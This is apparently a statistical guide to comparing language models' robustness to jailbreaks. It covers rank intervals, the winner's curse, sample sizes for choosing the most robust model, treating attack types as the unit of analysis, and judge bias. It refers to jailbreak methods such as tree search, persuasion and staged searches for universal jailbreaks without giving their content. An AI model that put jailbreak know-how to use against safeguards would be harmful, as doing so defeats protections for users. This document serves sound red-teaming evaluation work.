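Analysts often use the bootstrap to get a rank interval. They draw a new sample from the tested requests, with replacement, recalculate every model's score and place, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a model's places becomes its interval. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's simulation is similar, but it draws new scores directly from a normal distribution.

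The bootstrap's rank intervals are too narrow when models are equally or almost equally robust. If ten models have exactly the same true rate, any order of them is equally correct, so each model's true rank is the whole range from 1 to 10, and a correct interval has to include all of it. In the measured scores, though, chance typically puts the first model about 3.1 standard errors ahead of the last. The bootstrap starts from the measured scores, so it treats this gap as real. The leader falls behind the last model in only about 1.5% of the resamples, so its 95% interval leaves out tenth place.

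Neuhof and Benjamini ran simulations with known true ranks to test intervals meant to contain those ranks 90% to 98% of the time. When some models were tied, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% without ties. Intervals from Holm's procedure contained them 98% of the time with ties and 99.9% without.

Near ties cause the same trouble as exact ties, especially for intervals meant to hold for the whole ranking, so the problem remains even if two models always differ by at least a tiny amount. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet tested an extension of Marshall and Spiegelhalter's simulation that aims to cover all the true ranks at once 90% of the time. None of their simulated institutions were exactly tied. The table shows how often the extended method succeeded at different levels of variation in the true values.

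| Institutions | True spread half the standard error | Equal to it | Twice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 60% | 81% |
| 30 | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% | 7% |

Their own Tukey intervals contained all the true ranks at least 99.6% of the time in every case, but they were wide. With 50 institutions and the largest true spread, the Tukey intervals spanned 91% of the table on average, compared with 47% for the simulation method. When they adjusted both methods to reach 90% coverage in the worst case, the widths were almost the same, so the simulation method's intervals had been narrower mostly because their coverage was too low.

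Resampling can still be useful if the analyst first removes the measured differences between models, so that all of them have the same average, and then resamples to find how large a gap luck alone produces. Neuhof and Benjamini note that thresholds found this way usually give narrower intervals than Holm's procedure, because the thresholds account for how the models' scores move together. They also warn that this method needs large samples, and that the version in *csranks* is unsuitable for small ones. Four attack types, treated as the observations in a jailbreak ranking, are a very small sample.

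### The same scores with different units

A rank interval is only as reliable as the standard errors used to calculate it, and these depend on the unit of analysis. Neuhof and Benjamini showed how much the unit matters using MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They calculated rank intervals for 15 language models three times, using results from 100 questions per subject and 100 ways of phrasing the prompt. The average gap between any two models was the same each time, and only its standard error and the number of observations changed.

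| Unit of analysis | Observations per model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Every model has one exact place |
| Wording of the prompt | 100 | Nearly the same as for single answers |
| Subject | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth |

The narrow intervals in the first row hold only for these questions, subjects and wordings. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the analysis with only 57 wordings to check whether the intervals in the last row were wider just because they came from 57 observations instead of 100. The results hardly changed, so the models' order did vary more between subjects than between wordings.

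The same thing happens with the three Anthropic models in Franco's study, with tree search and persuasion combined. Each model's rank interval contains a single place when attempts are the unit of analysis, but covers all three places when the two attack types are the unit. In the second case, none of the gaps between models is significant, even before any correction.

Some subjects contributed almost nothing to the MMLU ranking. In virology, for example, nearly all the models were indistinguishable. Neuhof and Benjamini classified 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative and recalculated the intervals with the other 30. Choosing subjects by their results would normally make the intervals invalid, so they divided the permitted 5% error in advance, with 30% of it for choosing the subjects and 70% for ranking the models. A jailbreak tester could do the same to drop an attack type that fails against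 every model, but the new ranking would then apply only to attack types that separate the models.

A model's exact place can also rest on a difference too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini set an indifference margin of 2 percentage points, counting one model as better only if its lead was significantly larger than that. The intervals then overlapped even with single answers as the unit.

### Predicting a model's place under a new attack type

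A company may care less about a model's average place than about its place under the next attack type that appears. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a prediction interval for a model's rank on a new task. In a jailbreak ranking, each attack type would be a task. The method first finds the model's rank interval under each of the N attack types, then sorts the N lower ends and the N upper ends separately. If α is the permitted chance of missing, the prediction interval runs from the lower end in position

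(N + 1) × α/2, rounded down

to the upper end in position

(N + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up

Suppose a model in a table of ten has rank intervals of 1–3, 1–4, 2–5 and 4–8 under four attack types. With α at 40%, the two positions are the first and the fourth, so the prediction interval runs from the smallest lower end, 1, to the largest upper end, 8.

If the attack types are independent draws from one population, a new one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among the N already tested. The chance that it has the lowest lower end is at most 1/(N + 1), and the same goes for the highest upper end. An interval that spans all the tested attack types can therefore miss the new one with a probability of up to 2/(N + 1). If the analyst wants a lower probability of a miss than that, the formula gives first and last place as the bounds, which always hold but don't narrow down the model's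 place.

| Attack types tested | Highest coverage without trivial bounds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 39 | 95% |

These figures assume that the model's rank under each tested attack type is known exactly. With 95% rank intervals for each type, the guarantee drops by another five points, to 55% for four attack types. A 95% guarantee would require at least 49 attack types, with a 99% interval for each. More requests would narrow the interval for each attack type but would not change the numbers in the table.

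The same reasoning gives a better result when the only question is how far a model might fall. Only the upper end of the range matters then, and the model's rank under a new attack type exceeds it with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). Four attack types are therefore enough for 80% confidence, and 19 are enough for 95%. In the example, the model would place eighth or better under a new attack type with 80% confidence, minus the allowance for errors in the four rank intervals.

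The guarantees are minimums, and actual coverage can be much higher. In simulations with 200 observations per task, intervals with guaranteed coverage of 60% to 68% contained the true rank on new tasks about 90% of the time. But a tester with four attack types cannot check whether coverage is that high for a particular table.

With more tasks, a confidence interval for a model's average place shrinks, but a prediction interval stays about as wide because the model's place varies from task to task. In the simulations, the prediction interval's width barely changed between 20 and 60 tasks. More attack types allow a higher level of confidence, as in the table, and a better estimate of how much the places vary.

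A wide prediction interval can have two causes. In a ranking of 44 machine-learning models on 51 data sets, Neuhof and Benjamini found two leading models with identical prediction intervals. One had wide rank intervals on most of the data sets. The other had narrow intervals on some data sets and wide ones on others, and it did particularly well at predicting quantities rather than categories. In a jailbreak ranking, testing more requests would reduce the uncertainty about the first kind of model. For the second kind, a buyer would learn more from the model's rank under each attack type than from a single interval.

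## How to pick the most robust model without being misled by luck

A company choosing a model usually wants to know only which one is best. This is easier than ranking them all, because a ranking of ten models has to order 45 pairs correctly, while identifying the best model depends on only the nine pairs that include it. Statisticians have studied this smaller problem since the 1950s.

Choosing the best has a difficulty of its own, because the model with the lowest measured success rate has probably had some luck.

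### The winner's curse

Suppose ten models all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and testers send each one its own set of 100 requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, which is 5.4% here, and the exact binomial figure is 5.7%. The model with the lowest measured rate therefore looks almost twice as robust as it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

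The usual confidence interval offers little protection against being misled by luck. The exact 95% interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time for a model named in advance, but about 21% of the time for whichever of the ten models ranks first.

With 54 equally robust models instead of ten, the lowest measured rate would average 3.9%. Sending more requests reduces the error. With 1,000 requests for each of the ten models, the lowest rate would average 8.6%. The winner's curse also shrinks when one model is much more robust than the others, because that model gets the lowest measured rate whether it is lucky or not.

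### Retesting the winner

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of requests and estimate its success rate with another. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so in the example the winner's new rate would average 10%. The tester must either pay for extra requests or divide a fixed supply, and dividing it makes the choice of winner less reliable. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) raises this objection to data splitting and to related methods that add random noise before picking a winner.

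Retesting the leading model on new requests removes only the luck that came from the choice of requests. Suppose ten models are equally robust on average over all attack types, the attack-by-model interaction has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tester uses four attack types. The leading model's average on those four will typically be 7.7 points better than its average over all attack types. Retesting it on new requests with the same four attack types would reproduce that lead almost exactly. The tester needs new attack types to find out whether the lead extends beyond those four.

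### Correcting the winner's score

If a retest is impossible, the analyst can correct the first result. One way is to widen all ten intervals until there is a 95% chance that every one of them contains its model's true rate. The winner's interval then contains the winner's true rate at least 95% of the time. For ten independent scores, a table in Tamhane's *Statistical Analysis of Designed Experiments* (2009) gives intervals that extend 2.80 standard errors on either side of the score instead of 1.96. The drawback is that the winner's interval stays this wide even when the winner is obvious.

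Conditional methods take the size of the lead into account. They work out which true rates are plausible given both the winner's score and the fact that it won. If the winner is three standard errors ahead of the runner-up, the upper end of a 95% interval is 2.04 standard errors above its score, so the correction is tiny. If the lead is one standard error, the upper end is 3.9 standard errors above the score. If the lead is a third of a standard error, it is about 11 above, and the interval is too wide to be useful.

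*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls this the exploding interval problem and describes a solution from Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024). Their hybrid method uses part of the permitted 5% error for a wide interval of the first kind, which caps the width, and the rest for the conditional calculation. Because part of the error always goes to the cap, the hybrid interval stays slightly wider than the ordinary one, even when the winner is far ahead.

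A third approach pulls every score toward the average. If the models' true averages and the errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a model's true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by the reliability coefficient. In the earlier example with four attack types and 100 requests, the coefficient was 0.45, so a model that measured 8 points better than average would probably be about 3.6 points better. This correction accounts for luck in both the attack types and the requests, provided the attack types are a random sample. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) cites work on similar corrections in genetics and online experiments.

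### Bechhofer's sample size

These corrections improve the estimate for the winner but don't make it more likely that the right model won. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer worked out how large a test has to be for that. The method has four steps:

1. Fix an indifference margin δ, the smallest lead worth detecting.
2. Fix the probability of choosing the best model when its lead is at least δ.
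3. Calculate the number of requests, n.
4. Send n requests to each model and choose the one with the lowest success rate.

The calculation in step 3 uses the hardest case that the promise covers, in which all nine rivals are exactly δ worse than the best model. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result and let h = δ√n/σ, which is the margin measured in standard errors. If the best model's luck puts it x standard errors from its true rate, counting good luck as positive, it still wins as long as no rival's luck exceeds x + h. The chance of that is Φ(x + h) for each rival, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(x + h)⁹ for all nine. Averaging over x gives

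P(correct choice) = ∫ Φ(x + h)⁹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density. Setting this to 95% and solving by computer gives an h of about 3.42. The sample size is then

n = (hσ/δ)²

For success rates near 10%, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With a 5-point margin, n is 3.42² × 0.09/0.05², or about 420 requests per model.

The constant matches published tables. Tamhane lists 2.417 for nine comparisons at the 5% level, measured in standard errors of the difference between two models. That standard error is √2 times the standard error for a single model, so the equivalent constant is 2.417 × √2 = 3.418. The same numbers appear in tables for comparing several new treatments with an existing one. Dunnett (1955) took some of them from Bechhofer for *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. The two problems share their mathematics because both involve comparing one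 option with each of the others.

| Margin | 90% chance of choosing the best | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 320 | 420 | 650 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,630 | 4,060 |
| 1 point | 8,010 | 10,520 | 16,220 |

The table gives the requests needed per model to choose among ten models with rates near 10%. The margin affects the requests needed more than the number of models does. With a 5-point margin, picking the more robust of two models with 95% probability takes about 195 requests per model, and picking the most robust of ten takes only about twice as many per model.

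The 420 figure assumes the same σ for every model. If the best model has a rate of 10% and the others 15%, their results vary more and the number rises to about 520. A tester who knows nothing about the rates beforehand has to allow for the greatest possible variation, which occurs at a rate of 50%, and needs about 1,170. *Comparing Systems* (Goldsman, 2020) gives a similar calculation for four options, a 10-point margin and 95% probability. Its table lists 212 observations of each option, and the formula above gives 213 when σ² is 0.25.

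In the previous section, detecting a gap between 10% and 15% in a table of ten models with 80% power took about 1,460 requests per model. Bechhofer's method takes only about 520 for a 95% chance of choosing correctly, because its guarantee is weaker. It always names a winner, even when the lead is far from significant, and if the top two models are within 5 points of each other, it may well pick the second-best. But *Statistical Selection of the Best System* (Goldsman, Kim and Nelson, 2005) shows that, whatever the true rates are, the chosen model is within that margin of the best with at least 95% probability. That is enough for a buyer who is indifferent to a 5-point difference.

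### Using attack types as the observations

The same formula works when each observation is a model's success rate under one attack type. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 10 points and the margin is 5 points, the tester needs 3.42² × 10²/5² ≈ 47 attack types.

That figure assumes unlimited requests. With 100 requests per attack type and rates near 10%, it rises only to 51. The standard deviation matters much more. The tester would need 12 attack types if it were 5 points and 106 if it were 15.

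We can also use the formula in reverse to find how often we would pick the best model with a smaller test. The table again assumes ten models, a best model 5 points ahead of all the others, an interaction with a standard deviation of 10 points, and unlimited requests.

| Attack types | Chance of choosing the best of ten models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 6 | 41% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 40 | 92% |
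| 47 | 95% |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time, and testing with even two attack types improves on that. But with six, the tester is still more likely than not to pick the wrong model. Six attack types would give a 95% chance of picking the best model only if it led by 14 points.

The calculation assumes that the attack types are a random and independent sample, and that the interaction is normally distributed, independent between models and has the same variance for every model. Goldsman reports that Bechhofer's method works fairly well on non-normal data, but that unequal variances are sometimes a big problem and dependent data usually are. Unequal variances seem likely here, since some models resist nearly every attack type equally well while others have one serious weakness. A two-stage method that Goldsman attributes to Rinott handles unequal variances by running a pilot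 for each model, then taking more observations of the models whose results vary most.

Another method doesn't require the standard deviation. The tester records which model was most robust under each attack type and chooses the one with the most wins. If the best model is at least twice as likely as any other to win under a given attack type, then according to the table that Goldsman reproduces, the tester needs 23 attack types to have a 95% chance of choosing correctly between two models, 42 for three models and 81 for five.

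But the option that wins most often may not have the best average. In Goldsman's example, one inventory policy always earns $5, while another earns $1,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The first wins 99% of the time, but the second earns twice as much on average. A buyer would likewise have to choose between frequent wins and a better average if a model won narrowly under most attack types but failed badly under one.

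### Keeping a group instead of a single winner

A tester who can't run 47 attack types can still make a statement with 95% confidence by naming a group of models instead of one. Shanti Gupta proposed this in 1956. The rule keeps every model whose success rate is within

hσ√(2/n)

of the lowest. Here h is in Tamhane's units, so it is 2.417 for ten models and 2.160 for five. The true best model drops out only if some rival's measured rate is lower by more than this allowance, and the constant makes the chance of that at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any number of observations. With fewer of them, the group just gets larger.

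Suppose five models, A to E, have average success rates of 10%, 13%, 17%, 22% and 30%. The number of requests is unlimited, and the interaction again has a standard deviation of 10 points. Which models belong in the group depends on how many attack types the averages cover.

| Attack types | Allowance | Models that could be the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6 points | A, B, C, D, E |
| 6 | 12.5 points | A, B, C, D |
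| 16 | 7.6 points | A, B, C |
| 40 | 4.8 points | A, B |
| 104 | 3.0 points | A |

Two attack types rule out nobody, even though E's success rate is three times A's. Six rule out only E.

Jason Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best, from the 1980s, add how far each model might be from the top. For each model, the method gives an interval for the difference between its true rate and the lowest true rate among the others. The analyst takes the measured difference, adds and subtracts Gupta's allowance, and extends the interval to zero if it doesn't already reach that far. With 16 attack types, the five intervals are as follows:

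| Model | Average | Difference from the best of the others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −3 points | −10.6 to 4.6 |
| B | 13% | 3 points | −4.6 to 10.6 |
| C | 17% | 7 points | −0.6 to 14.6 |
| D | 22% | 12 points | 0 to 19.6 |
| E | 30% | 20 points | 0 to 27.6 |

The three models whose intervals extend below zero are the same ones that Gupta's rule keeps. The 95% confidence applies to all five intervals at once, so a buyer who picks A can be confident of giving up no more than 4.6 points. A buyer who prefers B because it is cheaper might give up as much as 10.6 points. Goldsman and colleagues mention using the intervals this way, to judge whether an option with other advantages is close enough to the best.

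### Spending more tests on close rivals

Bechhofer's method sends the same number of requests to every model, even if some are clearly too far behind to win after the first hundred. The easiest way to send fewer requests is to stop when the remaining ones can't change the result. In one of Goldsman's examples, the plan was to make 212 observations of each of four treatments and choose the one with the most successes. After 180, the leader had 130 successes and the runner-up had 97. The runner-up could reach at most 129 with its remaining 32 observations, so the experimenters could stop without losing any accuracy.

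Sequential elimination saves more by dropping weak models along the way. In a procedure that Kim and Nelson published in 2001, the tester starts with a fixed number of requests for every model and estimates S², the variance of the difference between two models' results on one request. After r requests, a model is out if its success rate exceeds that of any surviving rival by more than

(δ/2r) × (h²S²/δ² − r)

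or by more than zero once this expression turns negative. Here h² is a new constant, which depends on the number of models, the chosen probability and the size of the first batch. The threshold starts high, because early results are unreliable, and shrinks as requests accumulate.

For ten models, a 5-point margin, 95% probability and a first batch of 100 requests, h² is 9.42. If the best model's true rate is 10%, a rival at 25% would typically drop out after about 150 requests and a rival at 15% after about 270, compared with 520 for every model under the fixed plan. These figures assume that the models' failures are unrelated; if the models tend to fail on the same requests, S² is smaller and the test ends sooner. But two models tied at 10% could need about 680 requests each, so the procedure can require more requests than the fixed plan when the best models are nearly tied.

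An older rule from Bechhofer, Kiefer and Sobel suits models that rarely fail, because it measures the gap between the best model and its rivals as a ratio. Suppose a tester wants a 95% chance of picking the best of ten models when its odds of failing are at most half those of any other, as with failure rates of 1% and 2%. The tester can stop once the leading model has failed eight fewer times than each of the other nine, however many requests that takes.

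Machine-learning researchers call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. The tester either sets a required confidence and uses as few tests as possible, or sets the number of tests and tries to make the best choice. When the number of tests is fixed, a simple method is to drop about half the models after each round. With 3,000 requests and ten models, a tester could send 100 to each model, another 200 to each of the best five, and another 500 to each of the best two. The two finalists would each get 800 requests, instead of the 300 they would get from an equal split.

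FAR.AI's staged search for universal jailbreaks also worked by elimination, but the candidates were jailbreaks rather than models. The second stage used new requests, so a jailbreak that had passed the first stage by luck had to succeed again.

### When every model meets the same few attack types

Giving all the models the same attack types is good practice for much the same reason as giving them the same requests. When Goldsman compared two simulated queues, using the same customers for both cut the margin of error on the difference from 9.26 to 3.37.

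Testers go wrong when they treat one model's results as independent even though hundreds of them share an attack type. Goldsman and colleagues warn that the performance of selection procedures "seriously deteriorates" when observations of the same system are not independent. Suppose a tester follows Bechhofer's plan for ten models and a 5-point margin but spreads the 420 requests evenly over four attack types. If the best model leads by 5 points on average over all attack types, and the interaction between model and attack type has a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of choosing the best model is about 33% rather than 95%. Unlimited requests on the same four attack types would raise that only to 34%.

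Gupta's rule fails in the same way. With 420 requests per model, its allowance is 5 points. If the ten models are almost equally robust, the group it selects will include the true best model about a third of the time instead of 95% of the time. Hsu's intervals use the same allowance, so they are also too narrow.

Sequential methods can make the problem worse because they drop models before later attack types can expose weaknesses. In the first section's invented table, a tester who ran only persuasion and templates before eliminating models would have chosen Model C, which came last overall. Each round should therefore use a mixture of attack types, and later rounds should add new types rather than only more requests.

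All these guarantees still hold for the narrower question of which model is most robust on average against the four tested attack types, as long as the requests are independent and the judge treats the models equally.

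## Which designs would support a claim that one model beats another

A tester who reports that model A is more robust than model B could mean that A did better on the requests and attacks in the test. The tester could also mean that A would do better on new requests under the same attacks, or under new attack types similar to the tested ones. The broadest claim is that A is the most robust of many models. Each of these four claims needs a different test design.

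The table assumes that attacks succeed 6% of the time on average against model A and 8% against model B, and that the true gap between the models varies across attack types with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For the last claim, A has nine rivals, each with an average attack success rate of 8%. Except where the table gives another figure, the sample sizes give 80% power at the 5% significance level.

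| Claim | Unit of analysis | Test | Workable sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B on these requests and attacks | Response | Difference in average rates, with a standard error from repeated responses to each request | 1,000 responses per model, at least two per request |
| A beats B on new requests under these attacks | Request | Paired comparison of the two models on each request | 1,560 requests |
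| A beats B on new attack types like these | Attack type | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon test on the gaps | 25 attack types with 500 requests each |
| A is the most robust of ten models | Attack type | Bechhofer's method to pick A, Gupta's rule to prove that A is best | 17 attack types for a 95% chance of picking A, or about 50 to prove it, with 500 requests each |

For the first claim, chance enters only because a model may answer the same request differently each time. If each model always answered a given request the same way, one response per request would be enough to compare them, without a significance test. The figure of 1,000 assumes an intra-cluster correlation of 0.6, as in an earlier example. The second figure assumes that the models differ on 8% of requests. If their outcomes are unrelated, the tester needs about 2,550.

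The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction between the first two claims in a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI tests, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide.

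NIST illustrated these methods with 22 models on three ordinary question sets. It also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. A jailbreak tester could add attack types to a mixed model as a second random factor, though two attack types would be too few.

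For the last claim, proving that A is best takes about three times as many attack types as picking it, because picking uses Bechhofer's method, which always selects the model with the highest score, however small its lead. Both numbers depend heavily on the assumed 3 points. In the previous section, where models varied much more between attack types, picking a model that was 5 points ahead took 47 attack types.

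### How to spend 15,652 attempts

In the AI4I study, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 each faced 15,652 attempts, half of them tree search and half one-shot persuasion. Suppose another tester can afford the same number of attempts per model, success rates are near 7%, and the gap between two models again has a standard deviation of 3 points between attack types. If the tester spreads the attempts evenly over k attack types, the standard error of the average gap, in percentage points, is

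√(3²/k + 2 × 7 × 93/15,652)

The second term comes from chance variation in individual attempts. It is the same for every k because the total number of attempts is fixed, and alone it would give a standard error of only 0.3 points.

| Attack types | Attempts per type and model | Standard error of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,826 | 2.1 points | ± 27.2 points |
| 4 | 3,913 | 1.5 points | ± 4.9 points |
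| 10 | 1,565 | 1.0 points | ± 2.2 points |
| 30 | 522 | 0.6 points | ± 1.3 points |

The confidence interval shrinks faster than the standard error, because thirty gaps also give a much better estimate of how much the gaps vary. The measured gap of 2.43 points between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 would be significant with ten attack types but not with four. With only two attack types, doubling the number of attempts would leave the standard error at 2.1 points.

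The standard deviation of 3 points is an assumption. It is close to the 3.11 points calculated from the separate results for tree search and persuasion, but an estimate from only two gaps is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 99 points. If the true standard deviation were 6 points, thirty attack types would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

New attack types also cost money, because someone has to write or adapt the code, tune it and check that it works. Hardy and colleagues proved that spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable whenever models' relative performance varies between benchmarks, but their proof assumes that adding a benchmark costs nothing.

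Suppose this preparation costs $1,000 per attack type and each attempt costs 5 cents. Comparing two models would then cost about $3,600 with two attack types and $31,600 with thirty. For a tester with a fixed amount of money, the best number of attempts per attack type and model is

√[(sampling variance/variance between attack types) × (preparation cost/cost of one attempt on each model)]

In this example, the formula gives √(1,302/9 × 1,000/0.10), or about 1,200 attempts per attack type. With $3,600, the tester could afford only three attack types, which would lower the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.8. If preparing an attack type cost $100, the two-type test would cost about $1,800. That money could instead buy 12 attack types with 380 attempts each, for a standard error of 1.0 points.

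Sharing the preparation would help more than any change to the number of attempts, because the same code can attack every model in a ranking and next year's models too. AI agents can also do much of this work. They rewrote 30 published attacks for the comparison of ten older models.

Testers can also make fewer attempts. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's free tool optstop, which ends a test once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Cutting 57% of the attempts from the design with thirty attack types would raise its standard error only from 0.62 to 0.70 points.

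The savings might be smaller for robust models, because optstop collects more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Optstop also needs the tasks to be in random order. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* also recommends deciding when to stop as results arrive, and one of its rules is based on the smallest difference worth detecting.

A small first round of tests can save even more computation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes work by Perlitz and colleagues on HELM, a large set of language-model benchmarks, that ranked models in nearly the same order with a hundredth or less of the computation. Their procedure runs low-compute tests on all models and precise tests only on the top candidates. A small first round of jailbreaks would still need a mixture of attack types.

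### Keeping everything but the model the same

If every model faces the same requests and attack types, an unusually strong attack raises all the success rates and mostly cancels out of the comparison. With attacks that rewrite a prompt after each refusal, the final wording will differ between models, so testers have to fix the procedure instead, using the same attacking model, limit on attempts and judge throughout. The AI4I study used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, so the size of the gap between them is in doubt.

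Identical settings can still favour one model. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, discusses this problem for tests of what models can do. It recommends always using the same graders and scoring rules, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. Similarly, a jailbreak tester who wants to know how each model fares against a well-tuned attack could tune the attack separately for each model, with the same budget each time.

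A single judge can score two models unfairly even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each model's responses. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of the other's harmless ones.

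They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance. The judges rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model.

### Choosing attack types and holding some back

Testers who pick attacks by hand can easily end up with many that work the same way. A published taxonomy sorts attacks into classes, so testers can see which classes they have missed. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, bases its jailbreak testing method on a taxonomy because results from an ad hoc collection of attacks are hard to defend. Its taxonomy covers only single-turn attacks, so a test built on it would not measure robustness to attacks that unfold over a conversation.

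The testers can draw a few attacks at random from each class. Suppose they draw four from each of seven classes, 28 in all, and keep the budget of 15,652 attempts. If the 28 attacks were independent, the standard error of the gap between the models would be 0.64 points. If 80% of the variance between attacks came from their class, it would be 1.1 points, because the testers have sampled only seven classes.

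The testers could instead limit their claim to attacks from these seven classes, in equal shares. Differences between classes would then no longer count as error, and the standard error would fall to 0.4 points. This is a useful compromise between a claim about the 28 particular attacks and one about every kind of attack, but its meaning depends on how the classes are defined.

Some attack types should stay secret until the test, so that developers can't train their models to resist them. A NIST programme offers a precedent by testing models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme starts with models that process both images and text.

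Held-back attack types also show whether a model's lead extends beyond the attacks its developer knew about, but this check needs many of them. With 20 public types, 10 held-back types and 522 attempts per type and model, the test has at least 80% power to detect a change in the lead only if the lead changes by about 3.7 points or more.

### What to decide beforehand and what to learn from a pilot

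Before the main test, the testers should write down which models they will compare, how much weight each attack type gets, which judge they will use and the smallest gap worth detecting (the indifference margin). Otherwise they could try several averages and report the one that favours a particular model. The margin deserves the most thought because it affects how many attack types they need. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes 25 attack types in the first table, while a gap of 1 point would take 93.

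The number of attack types needed also depends on how much the gap between the models varies from one type to another, which testers can estimate with a pilot. They run a modest number of attack types, calculate the variance of the gaps, and subtract the part that sampling error would produce. With 200 attempts per type and model and success rates near 7%, the measured standard deviation of the gaps would be about 3.9 points if the true one were 3. Without the subtraction, the testers would plan for too many attack types.

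Even a good pilot gives only a rough estimate of the spread across attack types. If ten attack types give a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 5.5 points, even when the testers know every success rate exactly. With unlimited requests, detecting a 2-point gap would then take anywhere from 11 to 61 attack types. The testers could plan for a standard deviation toward the upper end of the interval, or start with 20 attack types and estimate the spread again before deciding whether to add more. Estimating it again does little harm to the final test if they look only at the spread and not at which model is ahead.

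In generalizability theory, researchers use a decision study to move from a pilot to a full design. They put the estimated variances into the reliability formula and try different numbers of attack types, requests and judges. For their agent leaderboards, Hardy and colleagues calculated that choosing the design this way could cut costs by up to 83%. They also checked their projections by drawing smaller sets of tasks from the existing data and measuring how much the ranking changed.

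### Keeping a ranking current when attackers adapt

The strongest objection to all of these designs is that attackers adapt to each defence rather than keeping to a fixed list. A lead measured carefully on thirty known attack types might therefore disappear a month later, when someone invents a new one, and the effort of measuring it so precisely might be wasted.

Someone worried about a single determined attacker would learn more from giving skilled people equal time with each model than from running a list of attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by AISI found that, for some kinds of harmful request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the effort experts needed to jailbreak them. Experts bring their newest methods to each test, so a measure of effort does not go out of date as quickly as a list of attacks.

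Comparing models by their average success rate over many attackers requires updating the test with new attacks. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Gray Swan gets new attacks for its tracker from public contests and records changes in a public changelog.

Renewing a test with stronger attacks makes every model look worse, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable. Schools and examination boards face the same problem when they change the questions each year, and they solve it by repeating some. A jailbreak test could likewise carry over some anchor attacks between editions. If ten attack types appear in both editions, testers can compare an old model with a new one on those ten, though only as precisely as ten attack types allow.

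Anchor attacks lose their value if developers learn to block them, since newer models will then look more robust than they are. Keeping the anchors secret slows that learning, and replacing a few in each edition limits the effect. Testers can also rerun an older model on the new edition as a reference.

Suppose attacks break a reference model 10% of the time in the first edition and 16% in the second. They break model A 8% of the time in the first edition, and model B, which came out later, 11% of the time in the second. A did 2 percentage points better than the reference model and B did 5 points better, so by this reckoning B is 3 points more robust than A, even though A's raw figure is lower.

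The calculation assumes that the new attacks would also have raised A's success rate by 6 points, which ignores the interaction between models and attack types. If each edition has 15 attack types and the gap between any two models has a standard deviation of 3 points across attack types, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 1.1 points, even with unlimited requests. Testing A and B on the same 15 attack types would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, so the leading older models are worth rerunning while their developers still offer them.

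### What testers should publish

Readers can't check any of the four claims from only a model's average and rank. The full table of success rates by model and attack type, with the number of attempts behind each rate, is the most useful thing to report. Readers can use it to calculate how much the gap between two models varies, treat attack types as the unit of analysis, or give more weight to the attacks that matter most to them.

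If an attack has several settings, Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate of every setting tested, along with the best rate, the mean, and the union coverage, which is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. In one of their experiments against Llama-3.1-8B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one setting succeeded on 43%. Someone who saw only the best rate would underestimate what a persistent attacker could do. Union coverage is a fair basis for comparing models only if they were all tested with the same settings.

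A ranking should give a rank interval for each model and state the unit of analysis used to calculate it, because the choice of unit determines whether the three Anthropic models can be told apart.

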